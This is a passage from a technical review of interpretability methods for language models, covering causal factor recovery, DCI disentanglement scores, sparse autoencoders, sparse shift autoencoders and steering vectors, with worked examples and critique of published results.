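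If there are too few coordinates, the encoder has to drop a factor or combine several. If there are too many, the spanning requirement still forces each coordinate to appear in some guess, so any spare coordinate has to track some difference between classes. In the simulations, Goyal and colleagues set the number of coordinates, d, to the true number of factors, which is unknown for a real model.

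The number of sampled cases affects which coordinates training prefers. Goyal and colleagues compare each case with five from the other class. Suppose occupation is 1 in the high-income class and −1 in the low-income class, and gender is a continuous score with a standard normal distribution in both. With the true factors as coordinates, there is about a 44% chance that at least one of five low-income cases has a gender score within 0.2 of a high-income case's score. If a₂ = occupation − gender replaces gender, as in the previous section's counterexample, the chance of an equally close match in a₂ falls to about 17%, because a high-income and a low-income person can have the same a₂ only if their gender scores differ by 2.

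A small sample therefore favours coordinates in which matches are common, whereas the theorem requires only that matches exist. With 100 sampled cases, the chances rise to about 98% and 69%, and with enough cases both approach 100%. Small samples work badly with many factors, however. If two cases also have to agree on ten independent yes-or-no factors, each with even odds, the chance of a match among five cases is only about 0.5%.

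The main formula searches both classes, but the appendix describes fixing one case and searching only among five from the other class. This difference also matters, because a female lawyer, for example, has no match among male accountants. If every lawyer had to match both middle classes, the pair loss would be lowest with all lawyers placed halfway between men and women, which would erase their gender. A reimplementation should therefore search both classes.

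### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Besides the MCC, Goyal and colleagues report three scores introduced in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018). To compute them, a researcher who knows the true factors trains a probe, a simple model that predicts each factor from the learned coordinates. The probe also gives a number Rᵢⱼ that measures how important coordinate i is for predicting factor j. For a linear probe on standardised data, Rᵢⱼ is the absolute value of the weight.

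**Disentanglement (D)** measures whether each coordinate captures at most one factor. Let Pᵢⱼ be factor j's share of the total importance of coordinate i. With K factors, the score for coordinate i is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.

A coordinate's score is 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score averages these scores, giving more weight to coordinates with more total importance, so unused coordinates don't count.

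**Completeness (C)** measures whether a single coordinate captures each factor. Let Qᵢⱼ be coordinate i's share of the total importance for factor j. With L coordinates, the score for factor j is

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log_L Qᵢⱼ.

**Informativeness (I)** measures how well the probe predicts the factors from all the coordinates together. Eastwood and Williams used the prediction error itself, so lower was better. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the error from 1, so that 1 is the best value for all three scores.

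Disentanglement and completeness can differ. Suppose an encoder has three coordinates, one for occupation and two for gender, and the probe gives equal weight to the two copies of gender. Each coordinate encodes only one factor, so D is 1, but the completeness score for gender is 1 − log₃ 2, or 0.37.

A representation can be highly informative without being disentangled, as rotation shows. After the 45-degree rotation from the first section, a linear probe still recovers both factors exactly, so I is 1. But each coordinate has the same absolute weight, 0.71, for both factors, so all the shares are one half, and D and C are zero. The table gives the scores for other angles, with two independent factors of equal variance.

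| Rotation | MCC | D | C | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 degrees | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 30 degrees | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

As factors mix, the disentanglement score (D) falls much faster than the MCC, so an MCC of 0.87 can occur with a D that indicates almost complete mixing. In practice, D rarely reaches exactly zero. When Eastwood and colleagues mixed known factors evenly and trained several kinds of probe on the result, D was between 0.08 and 0.21, so scores in this range are weak evidence of separation.

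Eastwood and colleagues also proved that if there are as many coordinates as factors and all three scores equal 1 with a linear probe, the encoder has recovered the factors up to permutation and scaling. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues find that the disentanglement score is reliable when the numbers of coordinates and factors match and the factors are independent, but can mislead otherwise. Their analysis does not cover discrete factors such as gender.

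### Artificial data

Goyal and colleagues first generated 20,000 cases with two or three normally distributed factors and assigned the cases to classes so that the sparsity assumption held. They used fixed formulas to turn the factors into a longer list of observed numbers. They then trained a separate network to compress and reconstruct these numbers, and used it in place of the language model.

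They compared their method with two baselines that lack the pair loss. One trains the encoder only to keep enough information for reconstruction, and the other also trains it to predict the class. Each cell in the table gives the MCC, then D.

| Factors | Mixing | Reconstruction | Reconstruction and prediction | With pair loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Linear | 0.76, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.21 | 0.99, 1.00 |
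| 2 | Nonlinear, sparse | 0.81, 0.24 | 0.72, 0.00 | 0.91, 0.97 |
| 2 | Nonlinear, dense | 0.67, 0.00 | 0.76, 0.02 | 0.92, 0.90 |
| 3 | Linear | 0.77, 0.34 | 0.65, 0.23 | 0.94, 0.99 |
| 3 | Nonlinear, sparse | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.54 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| 3 | Nonlinear, dense | 0.78, 0.51 | 0.86, 0.54 | 0.89, 0.89 |

In sparse mixing, each observed number depends on only some of the factors. Informativeness was 1.0 in every case except one, where a baseline scored 0.87. So the baselines nearly always kept the information about the factors but mixed the factors together, as the rotated coordinates do.

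The pair loss helped in all six settings, even though the two assumptions do not rule out mixed solutions when the factors are continuous, as they were here. This may be partly because common matches are favored in small samples. With three factors and dense mixing, the MCC improved only from 0.86 to 0.89 over the better baseline, but D rose from 0.54 to 0.89.

The nonlinear settings are easier than they sound, because a linear function of the observed numbers recovers the factors in every setting except dense mixing of three factors. With two factors and dense mixing, for example, the observed numbers include z₁ + 3z₂ and 2z₁ + z₂, which determine both factors. However, the encoder worked from the stand-in network's activations, and that network may have mixed the factors again.

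### Biographies with simulated answers

The next test used 20,000 real biographies from BiasBios, a data set that labels each person's gender and occupation. Goyal and colleagues sorted the occupations into high, medium and low income using US salary statistics. They simulated the answers to the six-figure salary question from gender and the occupation's income level alone, which gave the four classes of the income example. Only the activations came from the language models, so the test shows whether the method can find two known factors in real activations, but not whether a language model's own behaviour depends on few factors.

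| Model | Method | MCC | D | C | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Reconstruction | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| | Reconstruction and prediction | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| | With pair loss | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Qwen-7B | Reconstruction | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| | Reconstruction and prediction | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| | With pair loss | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
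| Llama-3.1-8B | Reconstruction | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| | Reconstruction and prediction | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| | With pair loss | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Reconstruction alone does poorly because a biography contains far more than two numbers can hold, and gender and occupation level are a small part of it. Adding prediction raises informativeness to about 0.84, close to what we would expect from an encoder that keeps gender only where it affects the class. If the groups are balanced, such an encoder would get occupation right every time and gender right 67% of the time (for the middle third and half of the rest). If informativeness is the average accuracy, it would score about 0.83.

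The pair loss also penalizes the encoder for discarding gender for the other occupations. Some lawyers have to match male accountants on the second coordinate and others female accountants, which is impossible if the encoder places all lawyers at one point. The rise in informativeness to between 0.97 and 0.99 suggests that the encoder learned to separate lawyers by gender, and that the search did not erase gender as described earlier.

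Although the method receives no concept labels, the class labels come close to providing them here. They determine the occupation level of every biography and the gender of everyone in the middle group. The encoder still has to learn that these are two separate factors and that gender also exists outside the middle group. Real behaviour might provide much less precise information about the concepts.

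Goyal and colleagues also used the true factors to tune the method. They chose the encoder's depth and width, from four options each, to maximize disentanglement on validation data. They scored the final encoder on separate test data, so the results are not simply overfitted. However, nobody could tune the method this way for a model whose factors are unknown. Their significance tests compare scores across five parts of the test data, which doesn't show how much the results would vary between encoders trained from different random starts.

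### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Goyal and colleagues ran the same test on 64 published SAEs from Llama Scope, a collection trained on Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs covered all 32 layers in two sizes, about 32,000 and 128,000 features. Because each SAE has thousands of features and there were only two factors, the team scored several selections of features. The table gives the scores for the layer with the highest disentanglement, a choice that favours the SAEs.

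| Coordinates scored | 32,000 features: D | 32,000 features: I | 128,000 features: D | 128,000 features: I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Two features that best predict the class | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Best feature for each true factor | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The last row is a best case because it uses the true labels to pick the feature that best predicts gender and the one that best predicts occupation. Its highest disentanglement score is still below that of Goyal and colleagues' encoder (0.76 versus 0.86). The gap in informativeness is larger (0.62 versus 0.98), so the selected features fall short mainly because they leave out much of the information about the factors.

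In the smaller SAEs, the two features that best predicted the class had a disentanglement score of only 0.08, averaged over layers. When the team added predictive features until informativeness reached 0.95, disentanglement averaged 0.41. The team suggests that SAE features are finer-grained than the two factors. For example, a "lawyer" feature and a "surgeon" feature would each cover only part of the high-income level.

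Mueller, Lee and colleagues found evidence of such splitting in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025). They trained SAEs on activations from two other language models, using generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features responded to only one concept, so disentanglement was high, but completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features. Probe accuracy generally levelled off at about ten features per concept. This helps explain why one feature per factor carried so little information in the biography test.

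The two studies have conflicting results for disentanglement, which was at most 0.68 for the full SAEs in the biography test. Their models and concepts differ, and the score is hard to interpret when coordinates far outnumber factors. Joshi and colleagues found that D for a linearly mixed encoder rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. The smaller SAEs have about 16,000 features per factor.

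The comparison favours Goyal and colleagues' method in other ways. They simulated a behaviour that satisfied the sparsity assumption by construction, trained their encoder to predict it, and tuned the encoder on the score they report. The SAEs were built to reconstruct activations on general text, without regard to any particular behaviour. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this last difference, and argue that an encoder aimed at one behaviour may be more useful to a researcher who wants to explain that behaviour. The results support using the class labels if they are available, but don't show that sparse changes are a better principle than sparse activity.

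A linear probe trained directly on gender and occupation labels would have been a useful addition. Mueller and colleagues found that such probes usually recovered known concepts much better than SAEs did. A probe can't discover unknown concepts, but it would show how much accuracy the new method loses by not using concept labels.

### The refusal case study

In the last experiment, Goyal and colleagues studied when Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B refuse requests. They collected 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 500 pseudo-harmful ones, which look harmful but aren't. They measured the probability of a refusal from common opening phrases, sorted the prompts into the high, medium and low refusal classes, and trained an encoder with two coordinates. The encoder had access to these classes but not to the labels for the three kinds of prompt. The team had no known factors to tune on, so they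 reused the settings from the biography test.

They then plotted the prompts in the two learned coordinates. With reconstruction alone, the three kinds of prompt overlapped. With prediction added, they formed separate clusters that differed in both coordinates. With the pair loss, the clusters lined up with the axes, and the team interpreted one coordinate as harmfulness and the other as topic. On this reading, pseudo-harmful prompts share their topic with harmful prompts but are no more harmful than the harmless ones. The plot for Qwen-7B looked similar.

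Goyal and colleagues admit that it is hard to check whether changes are sparse in a given model. They are encouraged that the coordinates seemed meaningful even though nobody had built the assumption of sparse changes into the data. To them, this suggests that the assumption suits naturally occurring data.

The alignment with the axes is weak evidence for this, because any two linearly independent changes are one-sparse in some coordinates. Three clusters can therefore line up with the axes of some coordinate system unless their centres lie on a straight line. The pair loss pushes the refusal classes towards this arrangement whatever the true factors are, and the kinds of prompt will line up too if they roughly match the classes. Using more than the minimum number of classes would be a better test, because a fourth centre might not line up with the same axes.

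The separation of the three kinds of prompt is more informative because the encoder did not have their labels. But we should expect some separation if the model refuses harmful prompts most often and harmless ones least often. The prompts also came from different collections, so the "topic" coordinate could reflect differences in wording or style.

The plots are the only evidence for the coordinates' names. If one coordinate is the harmfulness that the model uses, changing it inside the model should change how often the model refuses without changing the topic. Goyal and colleagues leave such steering to future work. It would require a way to turn a changed coordinate back into an activation, which their encoder does not provide.

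Mueller and colleagues ran interventions on their SAEs, and the results differed from what they had expected from the disentanglement scores. They raised the feature most correlated with each concept to five times its maximum activation and measured the change in every concept at the model's final layer. The target concept usually changed as intended, but others changed too. For one standard type of SAE on the small model Pythia-70M, the intended effect averaged only about 30% of the combined size of the side effects.

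## Working from pairs of texts instead of behaviour classes

A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) encodes the difference between the activations of two texts and keeps that code sparse. *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and a later version of the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Unlike Goyal and colleagues' encoder, an SSAE also has a decoder that can turn a changed coordinate back into an activation, so people can use it to change what a model does.

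The aim is to find steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed vector that someone adds to a model's activations while it generates text, to make a property such as politeness stronger or weaker. A common recipe, which *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) describes, is to average over pairs of matched texts:

v = average of [activation(text with the property) − activation(text without it)].

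This works best if the two texts differ only in the target property, but such pairs take a lot of work to write. If one text describes dark round spectacle frames and the other light square ones, the difference between their activations mixes shape and colour. The SSAE is designed to separate them by comparing many pairs, without information about which concepts changed in which pair.

| | Behaviour classes | Pairs of texts |
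|---|---|---|
| Data | Separate texts and the model's responses | Paired texts, without responses |
| Encoder | Neural network | Linear, plus an offset |
| Result | Coordinates for the factors behind one behaviour | Steering vectors for the concepts that differ within pairs |

Behaviour classes suit a researcher who wants to explain a particular behaviour, while pairs suit one who wants to control the model or has no particular behaviour in mind. Training an SSAE on pairs of biographies aims to recover any concept that differs within the pairs, such as the person's home town, even if that concept has no effect on the model's salary predictions.

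Working from pairs also avoids a weakness of the class-based method, which is that the learner can pick whichever two cases fit its encoder. An SSAE has to account for every pair in the data.

### Concepts as directions

SSAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. An early sign of this came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. In some embeddings, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman".

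Such patterns do not hold for all concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. Later work on language models found linear representations of relations whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but not of those whose terms occur together less often, such as company and chief executive.

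The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, refute the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute, so Lee and colleagues argue that a testable claim has to specify the model, layer, feature and data.

The result can depend on which feature is chosen. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

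"Linear" also has several meanings. One influential definition covers three properties: all changes in a concept lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. A proof unifies the three, but only for a model's last layer. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that features are stored linearly from the claim that later layers can read them linearly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same, much as the grades of recovery differ in which answers count as equivalent.

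SSAEs require the strong assumption that changing a concept by a given amount always adds the same vector to the activation. If "dark" moved the activation in one direction for metal frames and in another for plastic ones, colour would have no single steering vector.

Researchers can check how closely this holds by using pairs of texts that differ in one known property. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) did so for 36 data sets on the behaviour and personality of Llama 2-7B-Chat, and found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose activation differences pointed in similar directions.

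### The four assumptions

Let z be the vector of factors and x the activation. Joshi and colleagues first assume linear encoding:

x = Gz.

Each column of the matrix G is the direction of one factor. A model may have far more factors than activation dimensions, in which case no encoder could recover z from x. Subtracting one activation from another makes the problem smaller, because factors that stay the same cancel out. If both texts are English descriptions of spectacles, for example, neither the language nor the topic contributes to the difference. This leaves

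Δx = G_V δ,

where δ lists the changes in the varying factors, those that differ in at least one pair, and G_V contains their columns of G.

The next assumption is that the model encodes these changes without loss, so different values of δ always give different values of Δx. The number of varying factors therefore can't exceed the number of activation dimensions, which is typically in the thousands.

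The changes must also span the whole space of varying factors. For example, if darkness always rose by twice as much as thickness, the data would contain no information about their separate directions.

The last assumption is that the pairs are varied enough. For any two varying factors, some pairs must change one but not the other, and other pairs must do the reverse. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, so that any weighted sum of the changed factors has probability zero of being exactly zero.

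Changes can be quite dense under these assumptions. Suppose the descriptions of frames vary in shape, colour and thickness, each measured on a continuous scale, and there are three kinds of pair.

| Kind of pair | Shape | Colour | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Changes | Changes | Same |
| B | Changes | Same | Changes |
| C | Same | Changes | Changes |

No factor changes alone, but for any two factors, some pairs change one but not the other. In general, every pair may change all but one of the varying factors (nine out of ten, for example), provided that each factor stays the same in some pairs. The cup and tray from earlier do not satisfy this condition, because the tray never moves without the cup.

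Joshi and colleagues suggest that pairs are easy to collect because people can draw any two texts from a data set, or match social media posts with their replies. But if the two texts are unrelated, almost every factor may differ in every pair. A diverse collection could also have more varying factors than the activation has dimensions. Pairs that share a topic or a format are more likely to satisfy the assumptions.

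### Why mixing raises the count

Let r be the encoder and q the decoder, each a linear map plus an offset. Training solves a constrained problem:

minimise the average of ‖Δx − q(r(Δx))‖²,
subject to: average number of non-zero entries in r(Δx) ≤ β.

Suppose the code has as many coordinates as there are varying factors. Without the constraint, perfect reconstruction guarantees only that r(Δx) = Aδ for some invertible matrix A, so a coordinate may still mix several factors. The theorem sets β to the true average number of changed factors.

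If the three kinds of pair in the spectacles example are equally common, two factors change on average, so β = 2. Suppose one learned coordinate equals shape plus colour, while the other two follow colour and thickness. Shape changes in two thirds of pairs, but the mixed coordinate changes in all of them, because the changes in shape and colour never cancel exactly. The average number of coordinates that change rises to 1 + 2/3 + 2/3, or about 2.33, which exceeds β and breaks the constraint.

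The general proof, which Joshi and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Lachapelle and others, has three steps:

1. Because A is invertible, it is possible to match every learned coordinate with a different factor that it contains.
2. Each coordinate changes whenever its matching factor does, so the average count can't be lower than the true one. To equal it, a coordinate must never change while its matching factor stays the same.
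3. Every other factor changes in some pair where the matching factor stays the same. So the coordinate can't contain any other factor.

This recovers the factors up to permutation and scaling, but nobody knows the correct β for real texts. Even the true factors violate the constraint if β is too low, and the constraint may permit mixing if β is too high, as β = 2.4 would in the example.

### Replacing the count with a sum

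Gradient-based training can't directly minimise the number of nonzero coordinates, because a small change in a coordinate almost never changes that number. Joshi and colleagues instead limit the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. Like Goyal and colleagues' pair loss, this sum depends on the scale of the coordinates, so appropriate normalisation is crucial, as the team notes.

The proof covers the count but not the sum, and the two can favour different coordinates. For example, two factors might have perpendicular directions of length 1, with the decoder's columns also required to have length 1. Each change is close to +1 or −1, with slight continuous variation. Only one factor changes in 40% of pairs, equally often the first or the second, and both change in the other 60%. The table compares the true factors with the 45-degree rotation.

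| Pairs | Count, true factors | Count, rotated | Sum, true factors | Sum, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor changes (40%) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both factors change (60%) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.41 |

All four assumptions hold, and the count is lower for the true factors, but the sum is lower for the rotated ones. If the sum is limited to 1.5, an SSAE could reconstruct these differences almost perfectly with the rotated coordinates but not with the true ones.

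This failure is less likely when the sizes of the changes are more spread out. For example, if the changes are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the true factors have the lower sum (0.80 against 0.85). Joshi and colleagues used uniformly distributed values in their artificial data, and the method worked very well there.

| Varying factors | Most that change in one pair | MCC of SSAE | MCC without sparsity |
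|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.999 | 0.873 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.999 | 0.835 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.993 | 0.769 |

### From decoder columns to steering vectors

When the theorem holds, each column of the decoder's matrix is a multiple of one column of G. Suppose column k of the decoder equals λgⱼ, where gⱼ is the direction of factor j. Adding it to an activation gives

x + λgⱼ = Gz + λgⱼ = G(z + λeⱼ),

where eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This is the activation that the model would compute for a text in which factor j was higher by λ and every other factor was the same. So the column is a steering vector for factor j alone.

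Affine identification is not enough for this, because each decoder column could still be a mixture of the columns of G_V. For instance, a column equal to g_shape + 0.5g_colour would make the frames both rounder and darker. Undoing the mixing would require extra pairs that each differ in a single known concept, and the method is meant to avoid that supervision.

The decoder's columns are unlabelled, so to find out what each one does, a person has to add it at several strengths and read the text the model generates.

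### Recovery on two language models

Joshi and colleagues trained SSAEs on final-layer activations from two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. They built four data sets from pairs of words. The first pairs English words with their French translations, and the second pairs masculine words with feminine ones, such as "king" and "queen". The third contains equal numbers of pairs that differ in gender, in language and in both. In the fourth, half the pairs switch between English and French and half between English and German, which gives two correlated concepts.

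The other data come from existing collections on truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, and the gender and occupation of people in biographies. The table compares the SSAE's MCC with that of the best of four ordinary SAEs, one of which was pretrained on much more data. For Gemma, it also includes a linear probe, which uses concept labels.

| Data | Gemma: SSAE | Gemma: best SAE | Gemma: probe | Pythia: SSAE | Pythia: best SAE |
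|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Masculine–feminine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Correlated: French and German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
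| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The largest gain is on the correlated concepts in Gemma, where the SSAE scored 0.90 and no ordinary SAE exceeded 0.58. Joshi and colleagues expected an advantage here because the classical guarantees for sparse codes require nearly uncorrelated directions, while their own guarantee does not. But the advantage almost disappears on Pythia, where the SSAE scored 0.71 and the pretrained SAE scored 0.70. There, the SSAE clearly outperformed only the SAEs that the team trained from scratch, which scored 0.52 to 0.55.

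On Gemma, the SSAE beat the best SAE by 0.01 to 0.07 on truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, but on Pythia it did worse than the best SAE on sycophancy. The probe beat the SSAE on all three concepts in Gemma, with a perfect score on sycophancy. Unless the probe overfitted, a linear function of the activations captures sycophancy and no single SSAE coordinate does. In that case, the SSAE falls short because of its other assumptions or its training, not because the concept can't be read linearly.

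Several of these tests give little evidence about whether the method can separate concepts. The English–French, masculine–feminine and truthfulness datasets each vary only one concept by design, so there is nothing to separate, and the MCC is just the correlation between that concept and the best-matching coordinate. The sycophancy and refusal data also come from benchmarks with ready-made contrasting pairs. The method's main claimed advantage is that it can learn from pairs in which several unknown concepts change, but only the dataset in which gender, language or both change tests this in a controlled way.

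Even that set may not satisfy the assumptions. In the joint changes Joshi and colleagues list as examples, such as "Duc" with "Duchess" and "Hen" with "Coq", one word is always masculine and French and the other feminine and English. If all the joint pairs are like this and changes have fixed sizes, the joint changes all lie on a single line. The count then can't distinguish gender and language from two other descriptions, each of which replaces one of them with a mixture of both. The SSAE still scored 0.89 on Gemma, perhaps because the differences between real words vary enough to make the descriptions distinguishable.

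### Steering with the recovered vectors

The team measured steering accuracy as the cosine similarity between a decoder column and the activation difference in new pairs that differed in one concept. A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction. The SSAE's vectors were generally more accurate than those of the other methods, especially on the two data sets where more than one concept varied.

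In one experiment on generated text, Joshi and colleagues selected the SSAE decoder column that correlated most with gender labels in the biographies and added it to Gemma's final layer. They then counted gendered pronouns in continuations of prompts about male-dominated professions. Adding the column at a strength of 1 produced mostly female pronouns, while a vector from a published SAE had to be stronger to have the same effect.

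Steering can have side effects that pronoun counts don't measure. For the prompt beginning "The CEO of the tech startup announced", none of the three unsteered continuations was about the CEO leaving, but nine of the twelve steered ones were about a resignation, retirement or other departure. The vector may encode more than gender. A simpler explanation is that steering makes "her" likely as the next word, and "resignation" naturally follows "announced her". Telling these explanations apart would require prompts in which a pronoun constrains the topic less.

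### More coordinates than concepts

The theorem assumes one coordinate per varying factor. Nobody knows how many factors vary in real texts, so Joshi and colleagues used as many coordinates as the activation has dimensions in their main language-model experiments. In a comparison, the correct number of coordinates gave an MCC of 0.99 on all four word data sets and 0.93 on truthfulness. Using more coordinates lowered the MCC to between 0.69 and 0.76 but raised steering accuracy on every data set.

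Joshi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the lower MCC reflects more entanglement. A lower MCC need not mean more entanglement, because the MCC evaluates the encoder, while steering uses the decoder. Suppose two coordinates both encode gender, each in a random half of the pairs, and both have decoder columns close to the true gender direction. If gender changes by +1 and −1 equally often, each coordinate has a correlation of only 0.71 with the change, but steering with either column works well. Extra coordinates might also absorb differences specific to individual words, leaving a cleaner direction for the concept.

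Other work also suggests that good steering does not require a unique vector. Braun compared seven ways of phrasing the training prompts and found that the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly. In image generation, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) reports that two methods produced almost perpendicular directions for adding a smile, and treats both as valid.

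Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For a small steering strength α, adding a vector v changes the model's output by about αJv, where J is the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so we can't tell from the output which of them is the concept's direction. However, J differs from prompt to prompt, and the proof does not show that a single v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0 for every prompt.

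In experiments on two language models and five traits, such as formality, adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector made little difference. Vectors from two extraction methods also had similar effects, although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. The −0.54 case is hard to interpret because the two vectors point in partly opposite directions. Their effects may have been similar only because neither vector had much effect at that strength.

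Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a vector is a concept's own direction, and a low MCC is weak evidence that a vector will steer badly. Identifiability matters more for claims that a vector leaves other concepts unchanged or works in new contexts. Joshi and colleagues tested whether vectors work in new contexts by learning an English-to-French vector from words for occupations and applying it to words for household objects. The SSAE's vectors transferred well, while those from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. The theory predicts this kind of advantage, but the test covers only one concept, in single words.

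## Recognising when the assumption has failed

An encoder trained on changes that are not sparse still returns coordinates, and they often fit the data well. A researcher therefore has to recognise the failure from other signs, such as coordinates that differ between training runs or that always change together.

### Behaviours that depend on two conditions

Suppose a model's refusals depend on whether a request has a dangerous subject and whether the user states an intention to hurt someone. A permissive model might refuse only if both are true, and a cautious one if either is.

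| Dangerous subject | Harmful intention | Permissive model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Answers | Answers |
| No | Yes | Answers | Refuses |
| Yes | No | Answers | Refuses |
| Yes | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |

The permissive model answers a request that has a dangerous subject but no harmful intention. Copying in the intention from a refused request makes the model refuse. If the request instead has a harmful intention but a safe subject, copying in the subject has the same effect. Each factor alone can therefore change an answer to a refusal for some input. Goyal and colleagues call a factor necessary only if no other single factor can ever produce the change, so neither factor is necessary and there is no causal differentiating concept. The cautious model has the same problem, since either factor can turn an answer into a refusal.

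No single factor is necessary for changing the response if a behaviour depends on two or more factors, there are only two classes, and every combination of factors occurs. For each factor the behaviour depends on, there are two inputs that differ only in that factor and get different responses. Since there are only two classes, one input is in each, and replacing that factor is enough to move from one class to the other. This is true of every factor the behaviour depends on, so the change doesn't require any particular one.

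The income example also fails if the researcher records only whether the model leans towards "yes" or "no". Suppose it leans towards "yes" for male accountants, but "no" for female accountants and male painters. Changing a male accountant's gender would produce the same recorded change as making him a painter, from "yes" to "no".

Two classes give only one log-odds, so the predictions determine at most one direction in the factor space. An encoder with two coordinates can encode almost anything along the other direction, and runs from different random starts will probably differ there. Two classes also give only one guessed difference, which can't span two dimensions.

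Finer classes can fix this. For example, if the permissive model adds a warning when the subject is dangerous but the user states no harmful intention, there are now three classes.

| Change of class | Replacing the subject | Replacing the intention | Causal differentiating concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer → warning | Gives a warning if the intention is harmless | Stays a plain answer | Subject |
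| Plain answer → refusal | Gives a refusal if the intention is harmful | Stays a plain answer | Subject |
| Warning → refusal | Stays a warning | Always gives a refusal | Intention |

For the cautious model, the researcher could separate refusals that mention the subject from refusals that mention the intention.

The extra classes must respond differently to the two factors. Suppose the probability of refusal is low when neither condition holds, medium when one does and high when both do. Either factor alone can raise it from low to medium or from medium to high, but not from low to high, so none of the three pairs of classes has a causal differentiating concept. Goyal and colleagues used classes of this kind in their refusal study, so their assumption would fail there if refusals worked this way. It would be a warning sign if one coordinate predicted the classes as well as two.

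Classes can also be too fine. If each of the four combinations has its own class, the classes form a square in the factor space. Four pairs of classes differ in one factor, but the two diagonal pairs differ in both. The training procedure still estimates a one-sparse difference for every pair. The table gives the resulting pair loss for a square with sides of length 1, treating each class as a single point.

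| Rotation of the coordinates | Loss from the four sides | Loss from the two diagonals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 22.5 degrees | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| 45 degrees | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Among rotations, the loss is lowest at 22.5 degrees, halfway between the true factors and the fully mixed coordinates. At that angle, all six pairs deviate from sparsity by the same proportion of their length, so no pair stands out as the cause. The researcher could refit the encoder without some of the pairs. If two pairs are left out, the loss can reach zero only if those two are the diagonals.

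### Factors that cause one another

As the earlier example of moving a weather station up a mountain showed, an intervention on one factor can change others. Suppose a station's temperature is

temperature = 20 − 6 × altitude + local effect,

with altitude in kilometres. The local effect covers everything else, such as shade. The table follows a station at 1 km with a local effect of 2.

| | Altitude, temperature | Altitude, local effect |
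|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 16) | (1, 2) |
| Someone moves the station to 2 km | (2, 10) | (2, 2) |
| Someone heats the site to 18 degrees instead | (1, 18) | (1, 4) |

A learner optimised for sparse changes in values will represent a station by its altitude and the local effect, since only one of them changes each time. The fit is perfect, but the second coordinate measures how warm the station is for its altitude rather than its temperature. Texts can have the same problem, since a person who rewrites a painter's biography as a surgeon's will probably change the education as well.

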